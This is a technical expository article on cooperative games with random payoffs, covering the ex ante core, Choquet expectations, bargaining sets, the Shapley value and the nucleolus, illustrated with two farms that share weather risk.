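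Here x_i lists player i's payoff in each state, and u_i assigns a utility to the list. For two farms with square-root utility and payoffs of at least zero, the best contracts divide the 8 in the same way in both years. If farm 1 receives a, the utilities are √a and √(8 − a). An equal split gives utilities of 2 and 2, while a contract that gives farm 1 everything yields about 2.8 and 0. Because total utility depends on the division, no single number can represent the coalition. For risk-neutral players, the set contains exactly the vectors whose sum is at most V(C), so the expected worth is again enough to describe the coalition.

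The set fully reflects the players' attitudes to risk. But it requires that members can commit to payoffs in every state before the state is known, and Habis and Herings doubt that they can. It also turns the problem into a game without transferable utility. Grabisch and Lorenzini regard this as a step backwards, because such games are harder to handle and have many competing solutions.

### Comparing contracts by the worst state

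All these methods except the set need probabilities, and the set needs them too if the utilities are averages. Treating nature as an opponent gives the worst-case worth, the minimum of v_ω(S) over the states, which requires no probabilities. This worth is 0 for each farm alone.

Bossert, Derks and Peters (2001), in *Efficiency in Uncertain Cooperative Games*, a paper published in a journal in 2005, also look at the worst state, but they first subtract the coalition's worth from its payoff. Suppose there are two states with games w and w′. A contract pays coalition S a total of q(S) in one state and q′(S) in the other, and S judges it by

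min{ q(S) − w(S), q′(S) − w′(S) }.

One contract dominates another if this minimum is higher for every coalition under consideration.

The order of the two steps changes which contract the farms prefer. Under the even split, each farm always receives 4, which is 2 less than it could earn alone in its good year (wet for farm 1, dry for farm 2), so the minimum gain over working alone is −2 for both. The second contract pays 7 to the farm with the good weather and 1 to the other. Each farm then earns 1 more than it could alone in every year, so the minimum gain is +1 for both, and this contract dominates the even split. If the farms compared only their lowest payoffs, they would prefer the even split, because its lowest payoff is 4 rather than 1.

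No contract dominates the weather-tied one. In each year the farms' surpluses add up to 8 − 6 = 2, so they cannot both exceed 1. More generally, Bossert and colleagues show that undominated contracts exist exactly when the coalitions under consideration include a balanced collection. If farm 1 were the only coalition considered, every contract would be dominated, because farm 1 could always demand more from farm 2.

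The method ignores how likely each state is. A state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as any other.

### Belief functions and the Choquet expectation

Players sometimes have some evidence about the state without knowing the odds. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe such evidence with belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer introduced. A player distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of states and can put mass on a set without dividing it among the states inside. For example, a farmer puts 1/4 on wet, 1/4 on dry and 1/2 on "wet or dry" if half of the evidence gives no information about the weather.

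The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets that lie inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. For a wet year, the belief is 1/4 and the plausibility is 3/4. If all the mass lies on single states, the two are equal and form an ordinary probability.

The average of a payoff X under a belief function ν is its Choquet expectation. To calculate it, number the states from the highest payoff to the lowest, ω_1 to ω_d, and add up

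C_ν(X) = Σ [X(ω_i) − X(ω_{i+1})] × ν({ω_1, …, ω_i}),

where X(ω_{d+1}) counts as 0. Each step in the payoff gets the belief that the payoff is at least that high. For farm 1 alone this is (6 − 0) × 1/4 + (0 − 0) × 1 = 1.5. The farm would get 3 if the masses were 1/2 on wet and 1/2 on dry, and 0 if the whole mass were on "wet or dry". The expected worth and the worst case are therefore the two ends of this method, which can tell even odds apart from complete ignorance.

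Grabisch and Lorenzini write in their survey that a belief function induces a risk-loving attitude and a plausibility function a risk-averse one. For payoffs, these labels seem to be reversed. The undecided half of the mass could belong to either kind of year, so the probability of a wet year could lie anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and farm 1's average anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5. The Choquet expectation is the lowest of these averages under the belief function and the highest under the plausibility function. A farmer who uses the belief function would therefore trade the harvest for any sure payment above 1.5.

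The formulas in both of their papers describe a cautious player. Under a belief function the Choquet expectation is superadditive, C_ν(X) + C_ν(Y) ≤ C_ν(X + Y), so a combination of payoffs is worth at least as much as its parts valued separately. For example, the harvests of farm 1 and farm 2 are worth 1.5 each, but together they are a sure 6. The survey's label would fit if the numbers were costs, since valuing a cost of 6 or 0 at only 1.5 is optimistic, but the survey treats the worth of a coalition as a benefit. "Risk-averse" is not quite accurate either, because the player is risk-neutral when all the odds are known and is cautious only about the probability mass that they cannot assign to individual states.

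The worth of a coalition whose members share one belief function is C_ν(v_ω(S)). By superadditivity, the members' valuations of a contract cannot add up to more than this, but they can add up to less. Each farm values the contract that pays 7 or 1 at 1 + 6 × 1/4 = 2.5, so the two valuations add up to 5, although the farms are certain to earn 8 together. Under the even split, the valuations add up to 8. These farms would therefore reject the contract that dominates under the comparison of Bossert and colleagues. If the members hold different beliefs, the same earnings have a different Choquet value for each of them, and the coalition has no single worth.

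### What the choice does to the farms

In every actual year the farms gain exactly 2 by cooperating. The table shows the gain calculated under each way of valuing uncertain harvests. The joint harvest is a certain 8 in every row.

| How each farm values its harvest | One farm alone | Two separate farms in total | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Lower median | 0 | 0 | 8 |
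| Higher median | 6 | 12 | −4 |
| Average minus 0.2 × variance | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Worst state | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Choquet expectation, half the mass undecided | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

Only the average gives the actual gain of 2. The cautious methods give a larger gain because they include the benefit of removing risk. The higher median gives a loss, even though the farms earn more together in every year. Each farm demands at least 6, and no division of 8 can satisfy both. Whether a stable agreement exists can therefore depend on how the median is defined.

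### When the worth depends on outsiders

So far a coalition's earnings have depended only on the state, but they can also depend on what outsiders do. Suppose both farms can sell in the same small market, and in a wet year farm 1 earns 6 if farm 2 stays away but only 4 if farm 2 sells its stored grain there. Farm 1's expected worth is then 3 if farm 2 stays away and 2 if it sells. Forges and Serrano call such effects strategic externalities.

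They state the assumption that removes them within a general model by Roger Myerson from 1984. Each coalition S has a set of decisions D_S, each player i has a type, and player i's utility u_i can depend on everybody's decisions and on the full list t of types. The game has orthogonal coalitions if, for every coalition S, every member i of S, every decision d_S and any two decisions d and d′ of the players outside S,

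u_i((d_S, d), t) = u_i((d_S, d′), t).

Some models assume that what outsiders do makes no difference to a coalition's members. Without that assumption, theorists can use the amount a coalition can guarantee itself, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, or a partition function, which gives the coalition a separate worth for each way the outsiders might group themselves.

Even when coalitions are orthogonal, their payoffs can depend on outsiders' information, because t in the condition includes the outsiders' types. For example, farm 2's harvest depends on the weather, and farm 1 may already know what the weather will be. The assumption also doesn't specify what a coalition's members tell each other. Suppose the two farms must choose one kind of seed together, and the seed that suits the weather earns 10 while the other earns 4. If farm 1 shares a perfect forecast, the pair earns 10. If farm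 1 keeps it secret and they choose blindly, the pair earns 7 on average. Forges and Serrano question the characteristic function at the interim stage because members could share all, some or none of their private information, and each possibility gives a different set of feasible payoffs.

Before players learn their types, a coalition can plan a decision for each combination of types its members may have. Averaging over the common prior then gives each member a definite expected utility. Forges and Serrano conclude that, without strategic externalities, each coalition has a well-defined set of feasible expected utilities at this ex ante stage.

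## Contracts made before anything is known: the ex ante core

The two farms meet in winter, before anyone has a forecast. Both know the table of payoffs and the odds, and they want a contract that fixes what each will receive in a wet year and in a dry one. The ex ante core is the set of contracts that no farm or group of farms would reject at that meeting for one it could arrange itself.

### Contracts and blocking

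Ieong and Shoham call their model a Bayesian coalitional game. It consists of a set of players N, a set of states, an ordinary cooperative game v_ω for each state ω, a common prior π, an information partition for each player, and each player's preferences over random payoffs. They model which contracts are stable, but not how players arrive at them.

A contract pays member j the amount c_j(ω) in state ω. Feasibility limits the total in each state separately, so a coalition cannot cover a shortfall in one state with a surplus from another. A grand contract is a contract for the grand coalition. A farm on its own keeps its harvest.

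The players divide the money once everybody has learned the state. The farms can tie pay to the weather because both will see it. They could not easily tie pay to whether farm 1 bought a forecast, because farm 2 may never find out.

A coalition S blocks a grand contract ex ante if S has a feasible contract that every member strictly prefers based on the prior alone. The ex ante core is the set of feasible grand contracts that no coalition blocks. The information partitions play no role yet because nobody has learned anything.

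Ieong and Shoham illustrate the definition with two players and five states.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Player 1 alone earns | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 2 alone earns | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both together earn | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Contract: player 1 gets | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Contract: player 2 gets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

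Player 1 is risk-neutral, and player 2 values a payoff at its average minus 0.2 times its variance. The contract gives player 1 an average of 4 and player 2 a sure 3. Player 1 would average only 3.1 alone. Player 2 would also average 3.1 alone, but with a variance of 2.69, so player 2 values that payoff at about 2.6. Neither player blocks the contract. The pair cannot improve on it either, because they earn 7 on average and player 2 never values a payoff above its average, so their valuations cannot add up to more than the 7 they already reach. The contract is therefore in the ex ante core, but a risk-neutral player 2 would block it, since 3.1 is more than 3.

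### The expected-game theorem

If all players are risk-neutral, a feasible grand contract is in the ex ante core exactly when, for every coalition S,

Σ E[c_j] ≥ V(S), where the sum runs over the members j of S.

Here V(S) is the coalition's worth in the expected game. Ieong and Shoham omit the proof, but it is short.

Suppose first that the inequality holds for every coalition, and that some coalition S blocks. Each member then has a higher average payoff under the blocking contract than under the grand contract, so the members' average payoffs under the blocking contract add up to more than V(S). But the blocking contract is feasible, so its payoffs add up to at most v_ω(S) in every state, and therefore to at most V(S) on average. This is a contradiction, so no coalition blocks.

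Now suppose the inequality fails for some S, and let g be the shortfall, V(S) − Σ E[c_j]. The members choose one of themselves, k, to bear all the risk. Every other member j receives the sure amount E[c_j] + g/|S|, where |S| is the number of members, and k receives whatever remains of v_ω(S), which may be negative. This contract is feasible in every state. On average k receives E[c_k] + g/|S|, so every member gains g/|S| and S blocks the grand contract. Grabisch and Lorenzini use contracts of this form in their proofs.

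For the grand coalition, the inequality requires the players to receive a total of at least V(N) on average. Feasibility limits this total to v_ω(N) in each state, so they must divide exactly v_ω(N) in every state with positive probability.

Under the theorem, the players' average payoffs from a contract in the ex ante core must lie in the core of the expected game, which is an ordinary game. Every division in that core is also the average payoff of at least one contract. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the ex ante core is therefore nonempty exactly when the expected game is balanced. Testing this still requires one inequality per coalition, or more than a million for 20 players.

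If the game in every state has a nonempty core, so does the expected game. Grabisch and Lorenzini prove this by averaging one core division from each state. The converse is false. The game between the two farms whose crops both thrive in wet years has an empty core in a wet year, but its expected game is the same as the original farms', so an even split is in the ex ante core.

Averaging over states can also make the core of a majority game nonempty. Suppose that any two of three voters can take a prize of 1, and that a unanimous vote wins 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the unanimous prize is 1, the core is empty. But the three voters together win 3/2 on average, which is just enough to balance the game. The ex ante core contains only contracts that give each voter an average of 1/2. One such contract splits the prize equally, so each voter gets 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the state.

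### Fixed averages, unlimited yearly pay

For the original farms, the theorem requires each to average at least 3 and the two averages to add up to 8. Farm 1's average therefore lies between 3 and 5, and so does farm 2's. If farm 1 receives a in a wet year and b in a dry one, the condition is

6 ≤ a + b ≤ 10,

with farm 2 receiving 8 − a and 8 − b. The even split satisfies it, and so does the contract that pays 7 to the farm with the good weather. But the condition also allows farm 1 to receive 100 in a wet year and pay 92 in a dry one. On a graph of a against b, the ex ante core is an infinite strip between two parallel lines.

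The strip has no end because the farms can trade money in wet years for money in dry years. Farm 2 gives farm 1 one more unit if the year is wet, and farm 1 gives farm 2 one more unit if it is dry. The farms still divide 8 in each year and their averages stay the same, so two risk-neutral farms are indifferent to the swap, however large it is. If the probability of a wet year were 1/4, farm 1 would have to give only 1/3 of a unit in a dry year, because dry years would be three times as likely as wet ones.

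Grabisch and Lorenzini count the independent swaps in a game with n players and d states. They fix player 1 and the last state. For any other player i and any other state j, player 1 gives player i one unit in state j, and player i gives back π_j/π_d units in state d. There are (n − 1)(d − 1) of these swaps, and every other swap is a combination of them. Counting equations gives the same number. A contract has nd payoffs, and a swap must preserve the total in each of the d states and the average payoff of each of the n players. One of these n + d conditions follows from the rest, which leaves nd − n − d + 1 = (n − 1)(d − 1) independent swaps. The two farms have one, and ten players with twelve states have 99.

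In a three-player example, two states are equally likely. A player alone earns 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, a pair earns 6 and 4, and all three earn 10 and 8. The expected worths are 1, 5 and 9, and the core of the expected game is a triangle with corners (1, 4, 4), (4, 1, 4) and (4, 4, 1). The ex ante core extends this triangle without limit in two independent directions. For example, one contract pays (2, 4, 4) in the first state and (6, −2, 4) in the second, which averages to (4, 1, 4). Player 2 loses 2 in the second state but does not block the contract ex ante, because player 2 alone would also average 1.

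Grabisch and Lorenzini describe the ex ante core as an affine space, meaning a set without edges, such as a complete line or plane. This is true only when the core of the expected game is a single division, as with the three voters. The farms' ex ante core is a strip with two edges, and on each edge one farm averages exactly 3.

In practice, a farm that earns at most 8 cannot pay 92. If no farm may receive less than zero, a and b must both lie between 0 and 8, and the strip shrinks to a hexagon. The farms still need someone to enforce the contract, since a farm that owes money after the harvest would rather not pay. Habis and Herings (2010) study the case in which players cannot commit in advance.

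### A fixed payment plus a share of the risk

Suijs and colleagues considered contracts that split a random payoff in any way, but found the set of such contracts too large to compute with. So they limit each member to a fixed payment d_i plus a share r_i of the risk, which is the difference between the coalition's actual and average earnings.

The farms together earn 8 in both years, so they have no variation in total income to share. Each farm must receive the same amount in both years, and for risk-neutral farms the core contains only fixed payments between 3 and 5. A contract that pays a farm 7 or 1 depending on the weather is impossible, even though the weather determines how much each farm could earn alone.

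The narrower contracts are more flexible when joint earnings vary. In the project that earns 10 or 4 with equal probability, person A receives d + 3r in the good state and d − 3r in the bad one. If both people are risk-neutral and neither can earn anything alone, d can be anything from 0 to 7 and r anything from 0 to 1. Person A can earn up to 6 more in the good state than in the bad one, but never less, so the two cannot bet against each other and the core is bounded. With more states, the restriction also makes contracts less detailed. A full contract that divides all the money among n people has n − 1 free numbers for each state, while a contract with payments and shares has at most 2(n − 1) in total.

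Among risk-neutral players, the restriction does not affect whether a stable contract exists. The blocking contract in the proof above already has the narrower form, with fixed payments for everyone except k, who bears all the risk.

Suijs and colleagues prove a version of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem for players who value payoffs by quantiles. Let w(S) again be the coalition's highest quantile. The core is nonempty exactly when, for every balanced collection with weights λ_S, the sum of λ_S w(S) is at most w(N). A coalition S has no reason to leave exactly when its members' valuations of the grand contract add up to at least w(S), so a stable contract gives the risk only to players who value the joint earnings most highly. The theorem also holds for players who value a payoff at its average plus b_i times its standard deviation, where b_i is negative for a risk-averse player and zero for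 a risk-neutral one.

One of their examples shows how attitudes to risk change the division of a payoff. Player 3 owns the resources for making a product, and players 1 and 2 each own the technology, so player 3 can make it with either of them. The product's price is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 6. If everybody is risk-neutral, players 1 and 2 compete until player 3 receives the whole average of 3. Suppose instead that everybody values a random payoff at its 1/6 quantile, which is 1 for this price. One stable contract then pays player 3 a sure 1 and splits the rest equally between players 1 and 2. Each of them earns 1 on average but loses money with probability 1/6, when the price is below 1, so each values this share at zero. By their own standard they gain nothing, as in the risk-neutral case, although together they earn 2 on average for bearing the risk.

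The theorem implies that the core is empty for farms that use the higher median, since each demands at least 6. Full contracts do not help, because such farms can block any contract by raising the stakes. *Stochastic linear programming games with concave preferences* (2013) identifies a class of games in which the core is never empty, even when contracts can set a completely different split in every state. In these games, each coalition's earnings in each state are the solution of a linear optimisation problem, such as the best use of pooled stock, and the players' preferences are concave. Concavity means that the value of a mixture of two payoffs is at least the same mixture of their values. The higher median violates this condition, because each farm's harvest is worth 6 under it, but half of one harvest plus half of the other is a sure 3, which is worth only 3.

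A 1996 paper by Suijs and Borm gives a more general result for any players whose preferences have deterministic equivalents. A contract is in the core exactly when the players' equivalents of it are in the core of the ordinary game where each coalition is worth the largest total of equivalents its members can reach. The result also covers arbitrary splits of the risk, provided that this largest total exists. In the five-state example, player 1 alone is worth 3.1, player 2 alone about 2.6, and the two together 7, so player 2's valuation of a core contract can be anything from about 2.6 to 3.9.

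Convexity also guarantees a stable contract, but it needs a new definition because a coalition's payoff is no longer a single number. Suijs and Borm (1999), in *Stochastic cooperative games*, consider a coalition S, a larger coalition T that contains it, and a group U of outsiders. Suppose that U can join S on terms that leave no member of S worse off. In a convex game, U can then join T on terms at least as good for U, without making anyone in T worse off. They prove that every convex game has a nonempty core by building a contract like the one that pays each arriving player the value they add. Grabisch and Lorenzini point out that, unlike in ordinary games, all contracts of this kind can be in the core even when the game is not convex.

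Timmer and colleagues study contracts without fixed payments and define three versions of convexity, based on what a group adds, what a single player adds, and whether all the contracts built from arrival orders are in the core. In ordinary games the three are equivalent. In these games, the first implies the second and the second implies the third, but not the other way round. Each version guarantees a nonempty core.

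### When the players disagree about the odds

The expected-game theorem depends on the common prior. Suppose farm 1 gives a wet year a probability of 0.6 and farm 2 gives it 0.4. Each farm expects to earn 3.6 alone, so neither would leave an even split. But the pair can again bet on the weather, with a contract that pays each farm 14 in the year it considers more likely and costs it 6 in the other. Each farm expects 0.6 × 14 − 0.4 × 6 = 6, so the pair blocks the even split. A larger bet would block any such contract, so the ex ante core is empty. The same happens whenever two risk-neutral players have different priors and nothing limits their losses.

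Grabisch and Lorenzini allow each player to have a different belief function and to value pay at its Choquet expectation, the cautious average from the previous section. For this general case they have only a necessary condition. If a contract is in the ex ante core, every coalition S has at least one member j for whom

C_ν(v_ω(S)) ≤ C_ν̄(Σ c_i),

where the sum runs over the members of S, ν is j's belief function and ν̄ is the corresponding plausibility function. That member's cautious valuation of what S earns alone is no higher than the same member's optimistic valuation of what the contract pays S in total. The condition is weak. For the farms that disagree about the weather, the even split satisfies it for each farm, since 3.6 ≤ 4, and for the pair, since 8 ≤ 8. Yet the pair blocks that split.

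Grabisch and Lorenzini show that if all players share one belief function, a contract is in the ex ante core when the Choquet valuations of each coalition's members add up to at least C_ν(v_ω(S)). They present this condition as sufficient, but it is also necessary, by the argument used for the expected game. A sure payment changes a Choquet expectation by its own amount, so a coalition with a shortfall can again give sure payments to every member but k and leave k the remainder.

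With half the probability mass undecided, each farm is worth 1.5 alone and the pair is worth 8. If a contract pays a farm x more in one year than in the other, the two farms' valuations add up to only 8 − x/2, so the pair blocks every contract in which pay varies. The ex ante core therefore shrinks from the infinite strip to sure payments between 1.5 and 6.5. Undecided mass can also prevent betting between farms that disagree. For example, if farm 1 keeps these beliefs, its probability of a wet year can lie anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, while farm 2 may be certain that it is 0.4. Farm 1 never values a payoff above its average at 0.4, so the two valuations cannot add up to more than 8, and the even split is in the ex ante core.

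### Objections and counter-objections

When the core is empty, every contract faces an objection, but some objections are less credible than others. In the ex ante bargaining set that Grabisch and Lorenzini define, an objection counts only if no coalition can answer it. Suppose a coalition S blocks a grand contract with a contract of its own. Another coalition S′ can answer by counterblocking if it has a feasible contract that gives its members who are also in S at least what S offered them, gives its other members at least what the grand contract gave them, and makes at least one member strictly better off. The bargaining set consists of the feasible grand contracts for which every objection can be answered this way, so it always contains the core.

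Any two of three risk-neutral voters can take a prize that is worth 2 or 0 with equal probability. The expected game is the voting game from the beginning, so the ex ante core is empty. Suppose a contract gives each voter a third of the prize, and two voters object by proposing their own contract. Their expected payoffs sum to at most 1, so one of them expects at most 1/2. The third voter can offer that person the same expected payoff and keep at least 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 from the original contract. Every objection can be answered this way, so the original contract is in the bargaining set.

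The same argument works for every contract that divides the whole prize and gives each voter an average of at least 0 but less than 1/2. An average division of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 is therefore as acceptable as equal thirds. The bargaining set excludes contracts that favour one voter too much, but it still allows a wide range of divisions.

Grabisch and Lorenzini prove that the bargaining set is never empty if the players share a belief function. They also define a strong bargaining set, in which the coalition that answers an objection must include someone from outside the objecting coalition. If the players share a probability distribution and the expected game is convex, the strong bargaining set equals the ex ante core. They leave open whether a weaker restriction would be enough.

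For the farms with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the ordinary bargaining set contains every feasible contract, because the pair can answer any objection with a larger bet that both farms prefer. The strong version is empty because there is no one outside the pair to answer the pair's own objections.

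## The Shapley value and the nucleolus with random payoffs

The ex ante core contains infinitely many contracts for the two farms, and none for three voters competing for a prize that any two of them can take. The Shapley value and the nucleolus always give a division, and in an ordinary game each gives exactly one. The Shapley value divides the payoff according to what each player adds to coalitions. The nucleolus minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied coalition.

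### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages what a player adds on joining over all orders of arrival, each equally likely. For player i this is

φ_i(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over the coalitions S that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that i arrives just after the members of S and before everyone else. In a wet year farm 1 adds 6 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its value is 7. Farm 2 adds 0 or 2, so its value is 1.

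Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each.

Grabisch and Lorenzini define the Shapley contract, which pays each player their Shapley value in whichever state occurs. For the farms this is the contract that pays 7 to the farm with the good weather and 1 to the other. The formula for φ is a weighted sum of coalition worths, so it makes no difference whether one averages over the states before or after applying it:

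Σ π(ω) φ_i(v_ω) = φ_i(V).

The left side is player i's average payoff under the Shapley contract, and the right side is i's Shapley value in the expected game. Farm 1 gets 7 or 1, an average of 4. In the expected game it adds 3 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, also an average of 4. If the expected game is convex, its Shapley value is in its core, so the Shapley contract is in the ex ante core.

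### Equal averages, different risks

Many contracts give each farm an average of 4. The table shows three of them from farm 1's side. The last column shows how a farm values each contract if it subtracts 0.2 times the variance from the average.

| Contract | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Variance | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley contract | 7 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2.2 |
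| Large bet on the weather | 100 | −92 | 4 | 9216 | −1839.2 |

Two farms with this attitude to risk would block the Shapley contract and split the harvest evenly.

*Explaining the Uncertain* (2023), a paper on interpreting statistical models called Gaussian processes, treats the Shapley value as a random variable. It proves that only one such value satisfies versions of symmetry, efficiency and linearity for random payoffs. The mean of this value is the Shapley value of the expected game, and its spread depends on how the coalitions' worths vary together.

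Farm 1's Shapley value in each year is (v({1}) + 8 − v({2}))/2, so its variance is [Var v({1}) + Var v({2}) − 2 Cov(v({1}), v({2}))]/4. Each farm's harvest has a variance of 9, and the covariance is −9 because one farm does well exactly when the other does badly. The variance of farm 1's value is therefore (9 + 9 + 18)/4 = 9. It would be 4.5 if the harvests were independent and 0 if both crops thrived in wet years, in which case each farm would get 4 every year. All three cases have the same expected game. In the last case, the core is empty in wet years, but the Shapley value is still 4 for each farm.

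### Uncertain inputs and observed output

Pongou and Tondji (2016), in *Valuing Inputs Under Supply Uncertainty*, study production in which the supply of each input is uncertain. An input could be a worker's hours, a supplier's deliveries or a risk factor for a disease. Each input takes one of several levels with known probabilities, and a production function f gives the output f(x) for each list of levels x. For each list, they calculate the Shapley value ASV_i(x) of every input i that is present. The a priori Shapley value is the average of these values over all lists, Σ π(x) ASV_i(x), where π(x) is the probability of x. It equals the ordinary Shapley value when every input is certain to take part.

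After production, a manager may see the output Y without seeing the inputs. The Bayesian Shapley value then averages only over the lists that would have produced Y:

BSA_i(Y) = Σ π(x) ASV_i(x) / Σ π(x), where both sums run over the lists x with f(x) = Y.

The shares add up to the observed output. Averaging them over all possible outputs gives the a priori value again.

In one of their examples, four risk factors cause a disease, and each is present with probability 1/2. A person with none of the factors has no risk, a person with all four has a 70% risk, and the average risk is 23.4%. Epidemiologists then observe that half of some subgroup has the disease. Only two combinations of factors give a risk of exactly 50%. Both include high body mass index and high blood pressure, and the third factor is either smoking or a low intake of fruit and vegetables. Pongou and Tondji average the shares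 for these two combinations.

| Risk factor | A priori share (percentage points) | Share after observing 50% | Share in a different group with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 11.4 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| High body mass index | 6.2 | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| Low fruit and vegetable intake | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Smoking | 2.8 | 4.8 | 7.0 |

The last column shows a weakness of the example. A prevalence of 50% is an average over people, so not everyone in the subgroup needs to have a 50% risk. Half could have all four factors, with a risk of 70%, and the other half could have every factor except high body mass index, with a risk of 30%. Applying the paper's shares to this group gives body mass index a much smaller role. The method suits a single firm with a single output better.

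Total output may also give no information about the state. The farms together harvest 8 in both kinds of year, so someone who saw only the total would still assign each kind probability 1/2 and give each farm a share of 4.

The probabilities can come from the workers' choices instead of from nature. Pongou and Tondji also let workers choose how much to supply when their pay is their Shapley value. In one example, two workers lose 2 or 4 if only one works, depending on which one, and earn 6 if both do. Both working is an equilibrium, and so is neither working. In a third equilibrium, worker 1 stays idle with probability 1/3 and worker 2 with probability 2/3. If the workers follow this equilibrium, the common prior describes their own behaviour.

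### Noise and the order of arrival

Shapley values are also a common tool for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. The players are the model's input features, and a coalition's worth measures how well the model predicts with only those features. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, point out that this worth is often random, for example because training the same model twice gives different results. They write it as a fixed part v(S) plus noise. Let Γ_i be the average amount by which noise changes what player i adds. The Shapley value with noise is then φ_i(v) + Γ_i, which is the ordinary Shapley value of the shifted game

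v′(S) = v(S) + Σ Γ_j, where the sum runs over the members j of S.

The shifted game has no randomness, so all four axioms still hold. If the noise has the same average for every coalition, including the empty one, Γ_i is zero.

The shifted game can differ from the expected game, even though both have the same Shapley value. For example, the project that needs two people earns 10 or 4 with equal probability. If the fixed part is 4, the noise adds an average of 3 to the pair's earnings, so Γ is 1.5 for each person. In the shifted game each person alone is worth 1.5, although neither can earn anything alone. The Shapley value gives each person 3.5 in both games, but the core of the expected game allows either person to get anything from 0 to 7, while the core of the shifted game allows only 1.5 to 5.5. The result of Heese and colleagues is therefore useful for calculating Shapley values but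 not for testing stability.

The Shapley value also averages over orders of arrival, so what a player adds can vary even when every coalition's worth is known. Kargin (2005), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, measures this variation by the standard deviation of what a player adds to a randomly chosen coalition. In one of his examples, three players all have a Shapley value of 20, but their standard deviations are 17.2, 15.2 and 12.4. Player 1 adds 0 when joining first and 42 when joining last, while player 3 adds 6 when first and 36 when last.

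Kargin's measure is meant to capture what Alvin Roth called strategic risk, the uncertainty about how bargaining will turn out, as opposed to the ordinary risk of a lottery. It is relevant to players whose actual pay depends on the order in which they bargain. A signed contract that pays the Shapley value removes this risk, because the orders of arrival are then used only to calculate the pay.

For the farms, the weather creates much more risk than the order of joining. In a wet year farm 1 adds 6 or 8, depending on the order, so the standard deviation is 1. It is also 1 in a dry year and in the expected game. When both the weather and the order are random, farm 1 adds 6, 8, 0 or 2 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 10. The order accounts for 1 of this and the weather for 9. Heese and colleagues split the variance in the same way, with a third term for any correlation between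 the noise and the amount a player adds. In their experiment with twelve features, the variance from noise was up to six orders of magnitude larger than the variance from the order of joining.

### Excess and the nucleolus

The excess of a coalition S under a division x is

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S),

where x(S) is the total that its members receive. A positive excess is the amount that the coalition would gain by leaving, so a division is in the core exactly when it uses up all of v(N) and no excess is positive. To find the nucleolus, list the excesses of all coalitions from largest to smallest. The nucleolus is the division with the smallest first number, and ties are broken by the second number, then the third, and so on. The pre-nucleolus considers all divisions of v(N), while the usual nucleolus considers only those that give each player at least what they earn alone.

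In a wet year farm 1's excess is 6 − x_1 and farm 2's is −x_2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so the nucleolus gives 7 to farm 1 and 1 to farm 2. This is also the Shapley value. The two concepts always agree for two players but can differ for three. In the earlier example, player 3 can make a product with either player 1 or player 2. If the product sells for 3, the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5, 2). Players 1 and 3 then get 2.5 together but could earn 3 without player 2, so they would leave. The nucleolus is (0, 0, 3), the only division in the core. Whenever the core is nonempty, it contains the nucleolus, because some division has no positive excess and the nucleolus minimises the largest excess.

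Unlike the Shapley value, the nucleolus of the expected game can differ from the average of the nucleoli in each state. Suppose that in one state player 3 needs only one of the other two, as above, and in an equally likely state the product needs all three players but still sells for 3. The nucleolus is (0, 0, 3) in the first state and (1, 1, 1) in the second, so the average is (0.5, 0.5, 2). The nucleolus of the expected game is (0.75, 0.75, 1.5).

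When the worths are only estimates, whether the nucleolus is the safest choice depends on how the errors are related. Li and Conitzer (2015), in *Cooperative Game Solution Concepts that Maximize Stability under Noise*, look for the payments that are most likely to be stable once the true worths are known, assuming that the grand coalition's worth is certain. If every other coalition's estimate is off by the same amount, the best payments are those that minimise the largest excess. These payments form the least core, which contains the nucleolus. If the errors are independent, other payments can be more likely to be stable than the nucleolus. Suppose two players earn 2 together and an estimated 0 each alone. The nucleolus pays each of them 1. If a player's true worth alone is at most 0 with probability 0.5, at most 1 with probability 0.7 and never more than 2, the even split is stable with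 probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while giving everything to one player is stable with probability 0.5.

Li and Conitzer prove that no single distribution of independent errors with an ordinary smooth part makes the nucleolus best in every game. It becomes best only in the limit, as the estimates grow more precise in a particular way. Neither result applies to the farms, because one farm's harvest is above its average exactly when the other's is below.

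### Promise first, settle later

Charnes and Granot's prior nucleolus selects among the promises that add up to a given fractile of the grand coalition's earnings. As Grabisch and Lorenzini set it out, the excess of a coalition becomes the probability that it would earn more than its members have been promised:

e(S, x) = 1 − F_S(x(S)),

where F_S(t) is the probability that S earns at most t. The prior nucleolus first minimises the largest of these probabilities, then the next largest, and so on.

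Suppose the farms together earn 8 for certain. Alone, farm 1 would earn an amount distributed uniformly between 0 and 6, and farm 2 an amount distributed uniformly between 0 and 3. The prior nucleolus gives farm 1 about 5.33 and farm 2 about 2.67, so each has a 1/9 chance of earning more alone. The nucleolus of the expected game gives farm 1 less, 4.75 against 3.25 for farm 2, because it ignores that farm 1's earnings alone vary more.

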